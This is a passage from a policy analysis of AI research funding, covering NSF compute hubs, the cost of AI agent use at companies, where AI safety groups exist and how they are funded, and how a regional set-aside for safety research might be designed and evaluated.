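The hardware will also need replacing at about the time the salaries end. A consortium that spends $20 million on compute over five years and receives $10 million from NSF for staff pays an average of $4 million a year, while NSF pays $2 million. From the sixth year, the consortium would need $6 million a year to keep the same service going, 50% more than it paid before, just as its partners are deciding whether to buy new machines at all. If the partners stop paying, the staff will have nothing to run, and even if they continue, the university will have few people who know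 how to use the machines once the salaries stop.

Some staff will leave anyway. NSF wants hubs to create a pipeline of expertise from universities into industry, so a facilitator who leaves for a company counts as a success for the programme. Whether the region also benefits depends on where the company is. EPSCoR's good record of keeping tenure-track hires is a poor guide to whether hub staff will stay, because tenured professors have a strong reason to stay and a systems engineer can often work for a distant company without moving.

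Smaller institutions may not need their own specialists. The National Research Platform (2026) is a network of shared machines led by the University of California San Diego, the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and a Massachusetts computing centre. It manages systems and security centrally for institutions outside the top research category, and NSF encourages hubs with their own machines to connect to it. A college that relies on the platform builds less capacity of its own, but it would also lose less if its regional hub closed. The local role worth paying for is probably a facilitator who knows what the college's researchers are working on.

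### How far the money goes

AI companies' own spending gives a sense of scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, apparently mostly by running AI agents. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Fortune (2026) had reported more than $600 a day in mid-August, or $150,000 a year. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but if they are, the median roughly quadrupled in about three months.

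The table converts public money into the number of OpenAI researchers whose AI use it would cover for a year. The hub figures are only for comparison, because NSF does not let hubs spend their awards on compute.

| Public money | Amount per year | Researchers covered at August's $600 a day | Researchers covered at November's $2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average NSF research grant, FY 2025 | $192,400 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
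| Smallest expected hub award ($4 million) | $0.8 million | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Average hub award if NSF spends $100 million ($10 million) | $2 million | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| NAIRR operations centre | $7 million | 46.7 | 11.7 |
| All hubs together ($100 million) | $20 million | 133 | 33 |

The whole hubs programme would cover the AI use of about 33 typical OpenAI researchers, and an average NSF research grant would cover one such researcher's AI use for 80 working days.

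The comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. List prices are higher than what the AI costs OpenAI to run, and its researchers have little reason to economise. Academics can do a lot with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling fast. The comparison also omits the chips for training models and running experiments, which would be needed on top of the agents. The consortium's own compute could be worth several times the NSF award.

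Even with generous allowances, a hub can't give a university anywhere near the resources of a leading AI company, but it can narrow the gap between universities with a good cluster and those with none, which NSF says it wants to close. This suggests that, in AI safety research, hubs would help most with projects that need a moderate amount of compute, like the Louisiana team's security tests. Work that depends on large numbers of agents running all day will stay with companies or with whoever can pay their prices. A fixed five-year award is also poorly suited to costs that can change fourfold from one season to the next.

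### Predictions that could be checked by 2030

The likelihoods in the table are rough judgements based on the record of the older programmes.

| Prediction | Likelihood | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions in EPSCoR jurisdictions will lead fewer than half of the first-round hubs | 70% | NSF's list of awards |
| EPSCoR jurisdictions will have received less than 17 percent of NAIRR compute time | 75% | Chip-hours by state, if NSF publishes them |
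| At least two first-round hubs will have had their main compute running a year or more late | 55% | Hubs' annual reports |
| Fewer than half of the staff posts NSF pays for at the hubs will have a permanent place in a university or state budget | 80% | A survey of the hubs |
| NSF will have offered existing hubs a renewal, or a new programme they can enter | 60% | NSF's calls for proposals |

We could know in 2027 whether the prediction about who leads the hubs is right. EPSCoR jurisdictions include half the states but only about a fifth of the population, so they would get about five of ten awards if the awards were spread evenly by state and about two if spread evenly by population. Requiring applicants to bring compute should push the number towards two, while NSF's 20 percent target pulls weakly the other way. If EPSCoR jurisdictions lead five or more hubs, the compute rule is much less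 of a barrier than we would expect from the costs per resident.

The 17 percent for NAIRR is about the share of NSF money that these jurisdictions won in FY 2025, not counting EPSCoR's own budget. Their researchers might do better with compute than with grants, since applying for computing time takes less effort and they have fewer machines of their own. They might also do worse, because universities with nobody to help with applications will tend to submit fewer. A share well above 17 percent would be good evidence that lending compute reaches people whom ordinary grants miss.

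Delays are harder to predict. Most of the trouble at the Teaming centres involved money for buildings and equipment, and a consortium that rents cloud time has nothing to build. But getting chips, power and a grid connection for a data centre can take a long time, and a state legislature can reverse its decisions.

The prediction about permanent posts matters most for lasting capacity, and 2030 is early enough to act on it. Awards from the first round would probably run from 2027 to 2032, so a university that has not found money for its facilitators by 2030 has two years left. Most of the surviving Engineering Research Centers had begun planning with more than two years left. If NSF offered renewal, the posts would be safer for a while, but universities would have a reason to put off paying for them.

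## Can AI safety groups take root outside a few research hubs?

Public compute can reach researchers anywhere, but it doesn't pay their salaries, and few employers outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London pay anyone to work only on AI safety. Several groups elsewhere have lasted about four years, mostly by running courses and fellowships on philanthropic money, but their best people tend to leave. University departments in many more places publish on AI safety, broadly defined. That work is probably more durable because it depends on professors' ordinary jobs.

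### How many people work on AI safety, and where

The narrowest definition covers only the staff of organisations that exist mainly to work on AI safety. These organisations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, up from roughly 400 in 2022. About 620 did technical research, and the rest worked on governance, policy and advocacy. Roughly 380 of the 620 worked for organisations with their main office in the Bay Area or London. The biggest employers of technical researchers were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the AI company Anthropic.

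These totals are rough estimates, largely from organisations' own websites. They list 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which has about 18, count one organisation twice, and omit many Chinese groups. A contractor who mapped the field in spring 2026 had similar trouble, writing in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* that some people appear in senior posts at several organisations, and that many groups are only a website someone made in a weekend and never updated.

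The three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 2,328 AI safety papers from 2019 to mid-2026. These made up 4.2 percent of all their accepted papers over the period and 8.3 percent in 2026. An AI model classified the papers by title and abstract, with fairness and ethics in a separate class. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers both safety and ethics, and its dataset has about 20,700 authors. Only 4,564 of them, or 22 percent, had written more than one of the papers, so most contribute only occasionally.

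The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, uses the broadest definition, which is meant to cover everything commonly linked to AI safety and security. ETO warns in *Still a drop in the bucket* that the model it uses to find articles makes mistakes. The table uses the newer figures in ETO's *AI safety*. Highly cited articles are roughly the top 10 percent by citations, and an article with authors in two countries counts for both.

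| Country | Safety articles, 2019–24 | Highly cited articles | Share highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 230 | 19% |
| Singapore | at most 931 | 165 | at least 17% |

On this definition the field is not very concentrated. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has published the most articles. Of the top ten institutions, only Stanford, Berkeley and Google are in the Bay Area, and none is in London. Singapore is not among the top ten countries by number of articles, but a large share of its articles are influential. Some of the citations to those articles will be due to co-authors abroad.

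Part of the spread comes from what ETO counts. The car-parts maker Bosch ranks eighth among companies, so the data presumably include the safety of vehicles and industrial machines, which most of the dedicated organisations don't work on. ETO's figures also vary between periods, with the American share at 30 percent for 2018 to 2023 and 21 percent for 2019 to 2024. One year of new articles can't explain such a fall, so the classification or the records of authors' affiliations must have changed.

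### Who pays

Of the 2,328 conference papers, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, now called Coefficient Giving. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8. Dedicated safety organisations and their funders contributed to 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 but only 150 of the 954 from 2026. These counts miss acknowledgements in appendices, but universities, companies and general research grants now seem to pay for most published safety work.

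Companies do a lot of AI safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025, splitting credit for joint papers according to who wrote them. Companies had 255, or 20 percent of their papers on generative AI, and universities had 438, or 14 percent of theirs.

The dedicated non-profits outside the hubs, by contrast, depend almost entirely on a few philanthropic funders. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey by a Brazilian researcher, estimates that Open Philanthropy has spent roughly $800,000 in total on building the field in that region. It finds no safety-specific funding at the national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile or Mexico.

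The field has already been through one funding shock. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, stopped paying grants, and groups across Latin America cancelled outreach. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers enter the field, had received $425,000 by July 2022, including $200,000 from the Future Fund, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. It closed in July 2023. Losing the funder that had provided nearly half of that money may well have contributed, though the EA Forum page gives no cause.

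### Groups outside the hubs

AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, is one of the most developed African groups. It began as AI Safety Cape Town. Its executive director, Leo Hyams, was head of operations then, so the group has probably survived a change of leader. It may be changing its name again, because its donation page has the same text as that of the Cape Institute for Safe AI, and both pages name the American non-profit Ashgro as host.

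Its largest recent project was a three-month fellowship in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that it ended in April 2026 with ten fellows, chosen from about 1,000 applicants. At the time of an earlier appeal, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, there was money for only six. The organisers therefore found money for the other four, and drew on three philanthropic funders instead of one. The fellows came from eight countries, including the United States and Switzerland, and some have probably gone home.

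The ILINA Program finds and trains African researchers. It had run for two years when ILINA (2024) invited applications for a third, and *Junior Research Fellowship* shows that it was still recruiting in February 2026. It asked donors for $12,000 per fellow in Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, and it cites as part of its success alumni who joined leading programmes and organisations elsewhere. Its coordinator studied law in Nairobi and, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, is now a doctoral student at Cambridge. The programme has kept going with its leader based at least partly abroad, which is a modest sign of resilience.

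Latin America's best-known programmes, the Brazilian-founded Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at a Mexico City university, have both closed. But the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has grown to a couple of hundred members. It runs courses, workshops that reproduce recent papers in code, and a six-month paid scholarship, and its members have published on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. Much of that work comes out of weekend hackathons and small workshops. No Latin American university has a permanent laboratory for technical alignment research.

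Some groups are much more fragile. The volunteer-run AI Safety East Africa trained 40 people from six countries in 2025, and 22 finished the course. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* says the group may become inactive without funding. Its organiser, Mercy Kyalo, was asking for $5,000 and had raised nothing with 29 days left. In Manifund's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance*, a founder asks for $27,800 to spend six months building an institution instead of consulting for a living.

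| Group | Started | Who pays | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety South Africa | Before its present name, as AI Safety Cape Town | Several philanthropic funders | Active, possibly renamed |
| ILINA Program | About 2022 | Philanthropic donors | Active, coordinator at Cambridge |
| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | 2022 or later | Mainly philanthropic donors | Growing, no permanent laboratory |
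| Condor Camp and AI Futures Fellowship | 2022 or later | Mainly philanthropic donors | Closed |
| AI Safety East Africa | By 2025 | Volunteers | At risk |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | 2025 | British and Canadian aid | Active at the University of Cape Town |

None of the philanthropic groups has clearly survived losing its main funder. The table omits groups that never did more than set up a website, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate.

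Canada and Singapore look different because safety research there grew inside strong institutions, where people who already had permanent jobs turned to safety. Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded long before AI safety was a field, ranks near the top of the dedicated organisations by conference papers, though that count is generous. Bengio's newer non-profit, LawZero, is also in Montreal and had about ten technical staff in 2025. Singapore has a small community group, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, but its government designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as the national safety institute. The university is also among the ten institutions with the most highly cited safety articles on ETO's list.

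India publishes many AI safety articles, but they have had limited influence so far. The number it publishes each year grew about sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, but its articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American ones. The government is setting up a safety institute whose first budget may be 200 million rupees, a little over $2 million, according to *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

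### Public grants for safety research

A few governments pay for safety research directly. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which took proposals in 2023 and early 2024, got part of its money from Open Philanthropy, the field's main philanthropic donor. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and accepts applicants from other countries. In 2024, Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for its own safety institute, and the research charity CIFAR runs the institute's grants programme.

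None of the three reserves money for particular regions, and no government appears to run a regional set-aside for AI safety research. The nearest substitute in the United States is EPSCoR co-funding, which is not aimed at AI safety. A researcher in Arkansas or Maine could receive it for a safety proposal sent to an ordinary NSF programme.

Foreign aid comes closest to reserving money by place. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town in November 2025. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) names the UK's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre as its backers, and UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* describes it as one of 13 such laboratories in their joint programme. Researchers in Berkeley can't compete for the programme's money. The hub defines safety broadly,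 including democratic resilience and inclusive development.

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security has some of what the other African groups lack. A university hosts it, and its *About the Hub* lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. But only the doctoral student is likely to be there for more than a year or two. Aid budgets are also vulnerable, and Britain is cutting its own from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027.

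### Where the chain breaks

In AI safety, temporary funding often fails at the first step toward building a permanent group because it pays for courses and short fellowships instead of research posts. A three-month fellowship can produce a paper, but when it ends the group has to raise money for the next cohort and start again with new people.

Getting results is the easiest step. Much safety research needs no laboratory, and researchers can join meetings by video. They can download open-weight models and examine their internal workings, or pay to send test questions to closed ones. Researchers from a centre at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, far from any AI safety hub, did work of this kind with MiJaBench, a set of harmful requests in English and Portuguese that target different minority groups. They found that how often a model refuses can change sharply depending on which group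 the request attacks.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the internals of the strongest closed models or watch how a company trains them, and large experiments cost too much. A group far from the labs does best to choose questions that don't require inside access or large experiments.

The next step, winning open grants, is hard in AI safety because there are few to win. A biologist whose set-aside ends can apply to NIH, NSF, foundations and disease charities. An AI safety non-profit in Nairobi has perhaps four or five realistic funders, and several of them know one another and share advisers. Having several investigators apply protects a group less when one funder decides all their applications, because a change in that funder's priorities can lead it to reject them all. More money may be coming, since the spring 2026 mapping forecast a "flood" of new funding that year. If it comes from the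 same few sources, or from people who made their money in AI companies, groups will grow but their funding won't be much more secure.

Most of these groups also have no university to take over their salaries. Ashgro can handle a small charity's accounts but has no budget for permanent posts. The African Hub and the Goiás centre are better placed, although researchers in general machine learning posts at a university may move away from safety work when the special funding ends.

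The hubs also draw researchers away more strongly in AI safety than in most sciences. MATS, a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London, is the best-known route into the field and has trained 631 researchers since late 2021, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. It provides a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 of computing. When MATS advertised its ninth cohort, it had trained about 450 people, and more than 200 of them had gone to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute and similar employers. Nearly all the employers it names have their main offices in the Bay Area, London or Washington. EPSCoR states also lose many of their doctoral graduates, but mostly to a range of other universities and companies. A Kenyan or Argentine who trains in AI safety and wants a permanent job in it will find very few outside the hubs.

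### A strong group in a strong place can also close

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It was one of the first places to study the dangers of advanced AI. It had a famous director and substantial philanthropic grants, and was an hour from London. Oxford closed it in April 2024. By the institute's own account, the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

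Donors were still interested, so the failure was at the university. A set-aside that requires a university host would protect a group against the loss of a donor, but could expose it to this kind of dispute. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which started at the institute in 2018, left to become an independent non-profit in 2021 and had about 40 staff in 2025.

New York University's Alignment Research Group also closed in 2024, about two years after it started. Its founder, Sam Bowman, had moved to Anthropic. The group would have failed the test of surviving its founder, even though New York has many AI researchers.

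These closures harmed the field less than they would have elsewhere. A researcher who lost a job at the Oxford institute could look for another without moving house. If the Buenos Aires hub closed, most of its members would have to emigrate or change subject, and the region would lose their experience as well as the organisation.

### The case for keeping the field together

The best argument for concentration is that the field has many beginners and few people to teach them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organisations can't grow faster because they lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. In its summary, MATS adds that AI tools are raising the standard for newcomers. MATS runs a training programme and so has an interest in more training, but that would not obviously lead it to blame a shortage of mentors.

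Being near others also helps people start organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the London safety organisation Apollo Research, writes that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders have to know and trust each other first. Around a tenth of MATS alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded a safety organisation or start-up that was still active, though people who want to found something may be more likely to apply.

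In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 said they had gained research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The published analysis concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. Skill was the most common single answer, but the other three together had more than twice as many mentions. A résumé and a reference mostly help one applicant beat another to a job, so they add less to the field than to the individual.

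That survey was voluntary, and the happiest alumni were probably the most likely to reply. MATS is also selective, making about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants in summer 2026. Three-quarters of those who took part before 2026 now work in the field. Many of them would have done so without the program, and nobody has compared them with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

MATS has let some fellows take part remotely when their mentor preferred it, and it lets fellows who win an extension work from other safety hubs. Since MATS is the field's leading programme, this suggests that being in the same building isn't essential.

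### The case for spreading it out

Spreading AI safety groups more widely would let in people whom the hubs exclude. The Cape Town fellowship turned away about 990 people. Some will have been unsuitable, and many may have been applying to every program they could, but it's hard to believe that only ten were good enough. Visas also keep people out. MATS offers places in London to fellows who can't enter the United States, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, but British visas can be a problem too.

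Starting a group outside the main hubs is cheap. Manifund's *AI Safety Nepal* budgets about $11,000 for a five-week course followed by three months of mentoring. The stipend and computing for one MATS fellow would pay for nearly four such programmes. A fellow who ends up at a leading lab may contribute far more than a class of beginners, so the price alone doesn't show which is better value. The Nepalese programme would have to follow its students for some years to find out.

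Independence is a weaker argument for funding distant groups than it may seem. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that AI companies concentrated on alignment and testing, published little on what happens after a model's release, and had hardly touched the safety of AI agents by early 2025. Researchers outside the companies need to do that work, but they can be independent without living far away, as several Berkeley non-profits are. A distant group that depends on Coefficient Giving also has the same funder as many groups in Berkeley. Public money, whether from a regional set-aside or an ordinary grant, would do more for independence than distance would.

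Concentration may still narrow the questions that researchers ask. In the neighbouring field of AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) mapped a network of 2,502 authors and found that the most central topic, where researchers develop widely used concepts of fairness, was also the most concentrated by country and institution. This finding is about who does the work, and it doesn't show that a more varied group would have reached different conclusions.

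Language is the clearest case where location changes the research. Safety training tends to work less well in languages with little training data, and fixes made in English often don't carry over to other languages. People who speak Portuguese, Quechua or Swahili can find these failures much more easily, and MiJaBench shows that they can publish research on them. The failures matter everywhere, because anyone can type a harmful request in another language.

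Governments outside the hubs also need advice from people who know their laws. The University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* finds that no African country has a dedicated safety institute and that only Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa show meaningful activity. Latin American AI bills follow the EU's act closely, but none has a provision on losing control of advanced systems, which local experts might have added. There is little evidence yet that local safety groups have changed a law, so the argument for them rests on need. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes a network of institutes from Asia, Africa and Latin America that aims to test how AI affects people in their own languages and conditions. The network started in 2026 and has no track record yet.

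The shortage of mentors seems to be a decisive argument for the hubs only if all the mentors work there. Six of the eight mentors named by the Cape Town fellowship worked at universities or institutes in Singapore, Pittsburgh, Toronto, Seattle, Tübingen and Cambridge, Massachusetts. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so a new programme that borrows the same people adds little. A programme that recruits professors with permanent salaries adds teaching capacity to the field, and their universities already provide the permanent funding that most new safety groups never get.

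## How should a set-aside for AI safety be designed, and how would anyone know it worked?

The design choices here are inferences from general science funding. The older programmes are a fairly good guide to what to pay for, but less helpful on how many groups to fund and who should be able to apply.

### What to pay for, and for how long

The award should pay for posts that the university has agreed in writing to make permanent. German departments recovered from losing buildings but not from losing scientists, and most of the faculty EPSCoR helped hire stayed in their state. Project salaries are quicker to arrange, and easier to end if the group turns out to be weak. A permanent post may tie a university to one person for thirty years, even if that person gives up safety research in the fourth year.

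Seven years seems a reasonable length, though nobody has tested one length against another. It gives a new professor time to reach a tenure decision. Longer awards mean fewer of them, and a funder that commits money in 2027 can't know which safety problems will matter in 2034. Payments should fall in the later years, because directors of the Engineering Research Centers objected more to their funding ending suddenly than to how long it lasted. If the university doesn't fill the gap as promised, the group will shrink in year four instead of year eight. That is hard on the group, but the funder finds out while it can still withhold money.

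NSF has changed its policy on matching money. EPSCoR once required a dollar of local money for each federal dollar, and in 2013 the National Academies committee wanted some match on every research award to ensure that the state was committed. The current E-RISE rules, in NSF's *EPSCoR Research Infrastructure Improvement Program*, bar applicants from promising matching money for the first four years but require them to add 20 percent to what NSF pays in a three-year renewal. NSF's *Notice of Cost Share Requirements During Renewal Periods in EPSCoR Programs* explains that a match at the start can keep out new and underrepresented institutions. It also credits matching with long-term success in the old Track-1 awards, but gives no figures.

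E-RISE requires no match from universities in its first phase and a 20 percent match in the renewal. This is a sensible compromise, but 20 percent is too little to sustain a research group. NSF pays up to $8 million in the first phase and up to $4.5 million in the renewal, so a university's match is at most $0.9 million, against $12.5 million from NSF. A higher match would exclude some of the universities that a set-aside is for, so the funder might scale it to each university's own research budget.

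### How many awards, and who can apply

The National Academies committee recommended fewer and larger grants, with a smaller second track to give every state some basic capacity. A group of five researchers and two doctoral students would just exceed Kenna and Berche's lowest estimate of critical mass in computer science, which is six people. Each such group would cost $7 million, so a $70 million programme could fund only ten. The same money could fund 25 groups of two, which would reach more places and make the programme's effect easier to test statistically, but groups that small are a worse design.

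Co-funding is the safest way to spend reserved money because the proposal has already passed open review. It also encourages partnerships. Of the 120 awards that EPSCoR co-funded in FY 2025, 66 joined researchers in an EPSCoR jurisdiction with researchers outside, according to NSF. But co-funding pays for projects, not groups, and it needs an open programme to attach to, of which AI safety has few. A government could offer to pay for near misses in the UK's Alignment Project, for instance. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) puts its conclusion in its title. (A golden ticket lets one reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would not fund, and NSF wants to try them.)

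A funder can use a separate competition to request proposals from whole groups, but the competition can reward the wrong things. The *Report on the Evaluation of NSF's EPSCoR Program* records that in the early 1990s, EPSCoR reviewers marked down two proposals because they thought the work was already too good for the programme. As a remedy, the National Academies committee proposed scoring scientific merit first and the benefit to the state afterwards. A safety programme could choose its groups that way and then co-fund their members' proposals to ordinary programmes.

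Eligibility by state fits AI safety badly, though it is simple and popular in the Senate. A state's share of NSF money covers every science, so a large telescope can raise the share of a state where nobody works on AI. Eligibility by institution could use the legal definition of an emerging research institution, which spends less than $50 million a year in federal research money, but many of these institutions are in cities with strong research. Eligibility by investigator would find newcomers anywhere, but the money could leave with investigators who move. E-RISE limits this by requiring lead investigators to hold at least a half-time appointment in an eligible jurisdiction.

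A set-aside for AI safety would make more sense if it were open to any university outside the main hubs that has a good department in a relevant subject and fewer than, say, three people working mainly on safety. Someone would have to count those people, and universities would dispute the counts. The rule would also exclude universities with no such department, where a safety group would be least likely to last.

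An exit rule should apply to the group and its host, not the state. NSF renews each E-RISE award only once, but a university in the final year of an award that will not be renewed can apply to lead a new one. A safety programme could bar a host from further reserved safety money for five years after an award ends. Some good groups would then close because their award ended in a bad year for grants. A one-year extension, available only if the national funding rate had fallen below an agreed level, would protect them.

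An established partner group could ease the shortage of mentors by supervising junior researchers and introducing them to funders. EPSCoR money can't pay anyone outside the eligible jurisdictions, so outside partners work unpaid and may give the project little time. A safety award should pay the partner for specific help, such as hosting each researcher for two months. But the partner is also the employer most likely to hire the group's best people. A partner in Pittsburgh or Montreal is probably a smaller risk than one in Berkeley.

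### An example budget

The figures in this table are illustrative, in thousands of dollars at constant prices. They assume that five posts each cost $200,000 a year including benefits, which is far less than AI companies pay, and that on average half the posts are filled during the first year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Total | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
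| Salary bill | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,500 | 1,000 |
| Paid by university | 0 | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Paid by award | 500 | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 3,500 | 0 |
| Computing | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,400 | 200, from open grants |
| Partner and travel | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 560 | 80, from open grants |
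| Tracking of researchers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 140 | Paid by the funder |
| Overheads at 25 percent | 200 | 325 | 275 | 225 | 175 | 125 | 75 | 1,400 | 0 |
| **Award total** | 1,000 | 1,625 | 1,375 | 1,125 | 875 | 625 | 375 | 7,000 | 0 |

The university pays none of the salary bill for the first two years, then a fifth more of it each year until it pays the whole bill in year seven. The funder should release the year-four payment only once the five posts are in the university's permanent budget.

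This is a demanding deal for a small university. It spends $3 million over seven years, gets $1.4 million back in overheads, and then has to spend $1 million a year indefinitely. It could recover some of that by having the five people teach, but this would slow their research. Many American universities charge overheads much higher than 25 percent. At 50 percent, the same plan would cost the funder $8.4 million.

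The group needs about $280,000 in year eight for computing and travel. An average NSF research grant of $192,400 a year leaves about $154,000 after overheads at 25 percent, so two active grants would roughly cover it. Keeping two grants active takes about 3.7 proposals a year at NSF's recent success rate, which is less than one per person. If the group falls short, it loses computing time but keeps its people, which is the main advantage of having the university pay the salaries.

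The computing budget would cover only a third of what OpenAI's median researcher was using in November 2026, so the group would have to choose questions that don't need many AI agents and apply for public compute such as NAIRR.

### The same money as seven one-year grants

Suppose the funder instead offers $1 million a year in one-year project grants. If the group wins all seven grants and spends the same as in the example budget on computing, travel, tracking and overheads, it has $3.5 million for salaries. That pays for 17.5 person-years of work, compared with 32.5 in the example budget. The difference is entirely due to the university's $3 million contribution in the example, which a university has little reason to offer for a grant that may end in months. The group would also have no permanent posts in year eight.

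The group is also unlikely to win all seven grants. Even if each renewal had an 80 percent chance, only about a quarter of groups would win all six. In open competition at an 18 percent success rate, a group would need to submit about 39 proposals on average to win seven grants. The funder could promise all seven in advance, but that would have the same effect as a seven-year award and require more paperwork.

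One-year grants let the funder stop after a bad year, follow the field as it changes, or give the money to seven teams. They work best for professors who have permanent salaries and need money only for computing and students. Much of the safety research outside the hubs comes from such people, so a funder that wants papers soon, and doesn't mind where their authors work in ten years, should probably choose one-year grants.

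### Why the 0.75 percent line makes a poor test

Evaluators could test EPSCoR much as Becker and colleagues tested EU aid, by comparing states just below the eligibility line with states just above it. In simplified form:

later growth in funding = a + b × eligible + c × (share − 0.75) + error

Here "eligible" is 1 for states below the line and 0 for the rest, and c allows growth to vary with a state's share. The programme's effect is b, the jump at the line.

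Too few states are near the line for this to work. In NSF's figures for FY 2019 to FY 2023, six states had between 0.60 and 0.75 percent. Only Alabama was between 0.75 and 0.90, and the freeze on membership keeps it eligible. The nearest states without access were Utah (0.92), Missouri (0.93), Connecticut (1.05) and Tennessee (1.10).

Between FY 2019 and FY 2023, total NSF funding, including EPSCoR awards, grew by an average of 24 percent in the six states below the line and 27 percent in those four. Growth among the six ranged from −2 percent in Alaska to 63 percent in Iowa. With that much variation, the difference between the two averages would have to be nearly 40 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, which is more than any plausible programme could achieve in four years.

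Adding earlier years helps little. In *FY2012 Eligibility*, an older NSF table, Connecticut was the only state between 0.76 and 1 percent, and several of the states just below the eligibility line are still there now. Consecutive five-year averages also share four years of data, so they are not independent.

Accounting can determine which side of the line a state is on. South Carolina's share is 0.61 percent, but it would be about 0.79 percent if it included the $78 million that NSF sent to other federal agencies there. Some states just above the line also keep their access under the grace period. The freeze means there will be no new entries or exits to study until FY 2028 at the earliest.

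Even a clear result would apply only to states close to the cutoff, not to Wyoming or Maine. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), a study of Swiss grants, notes this limit of cutoff designs and instead matches funded researchers with unfunded ones in the same field who had similar review scores. This was possible because the score needed to win varied with the pool of proposals. A safety programme with several rounds could do the same, though reviewers may notice things that affect later success but aren't reflected in their scores.

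### Better comparisons

The best test is a lottery among applicants whose proposals reviewers can't rank. The panel funds the clearly best proposals, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws at random from the rest. Winners and losers of the draw differ only by luck, so if their later results differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is the effect of the award.

Funders already use such lotteries, mostly to save reviewers' time or reduce bias. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) lists the Swiss National Science Foundation, the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and others. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most of these funders set a minimum quality and draw from all proposals above it, so a weaker proposal can beat a clearly stronger one. Confining the draw to a middle band reduces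 that problem, but a small rise in one proposal's score can bring it into the draw and cut the other entrants' chances from a half to a third.

Since 2022 the British Academy has drawn its Small Research Grants at random from applications that pass a quality threshold, which about 60 percent do. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round, but the share of awards going outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or to independent researchers, rose only from 85 to 87 percent, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). So a lottery by itself seems to do little for regions. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (an Academy employee) find in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* that the rise in applicants was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian researchers.

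The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research that came out of grants lasting up to two years. A trial of seven-year awards would need to run far longer. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018), a theoretical study, finds that lotteries can reduce the effort applicants waste when few proposals win, but that they lower the average value of the funded projects.

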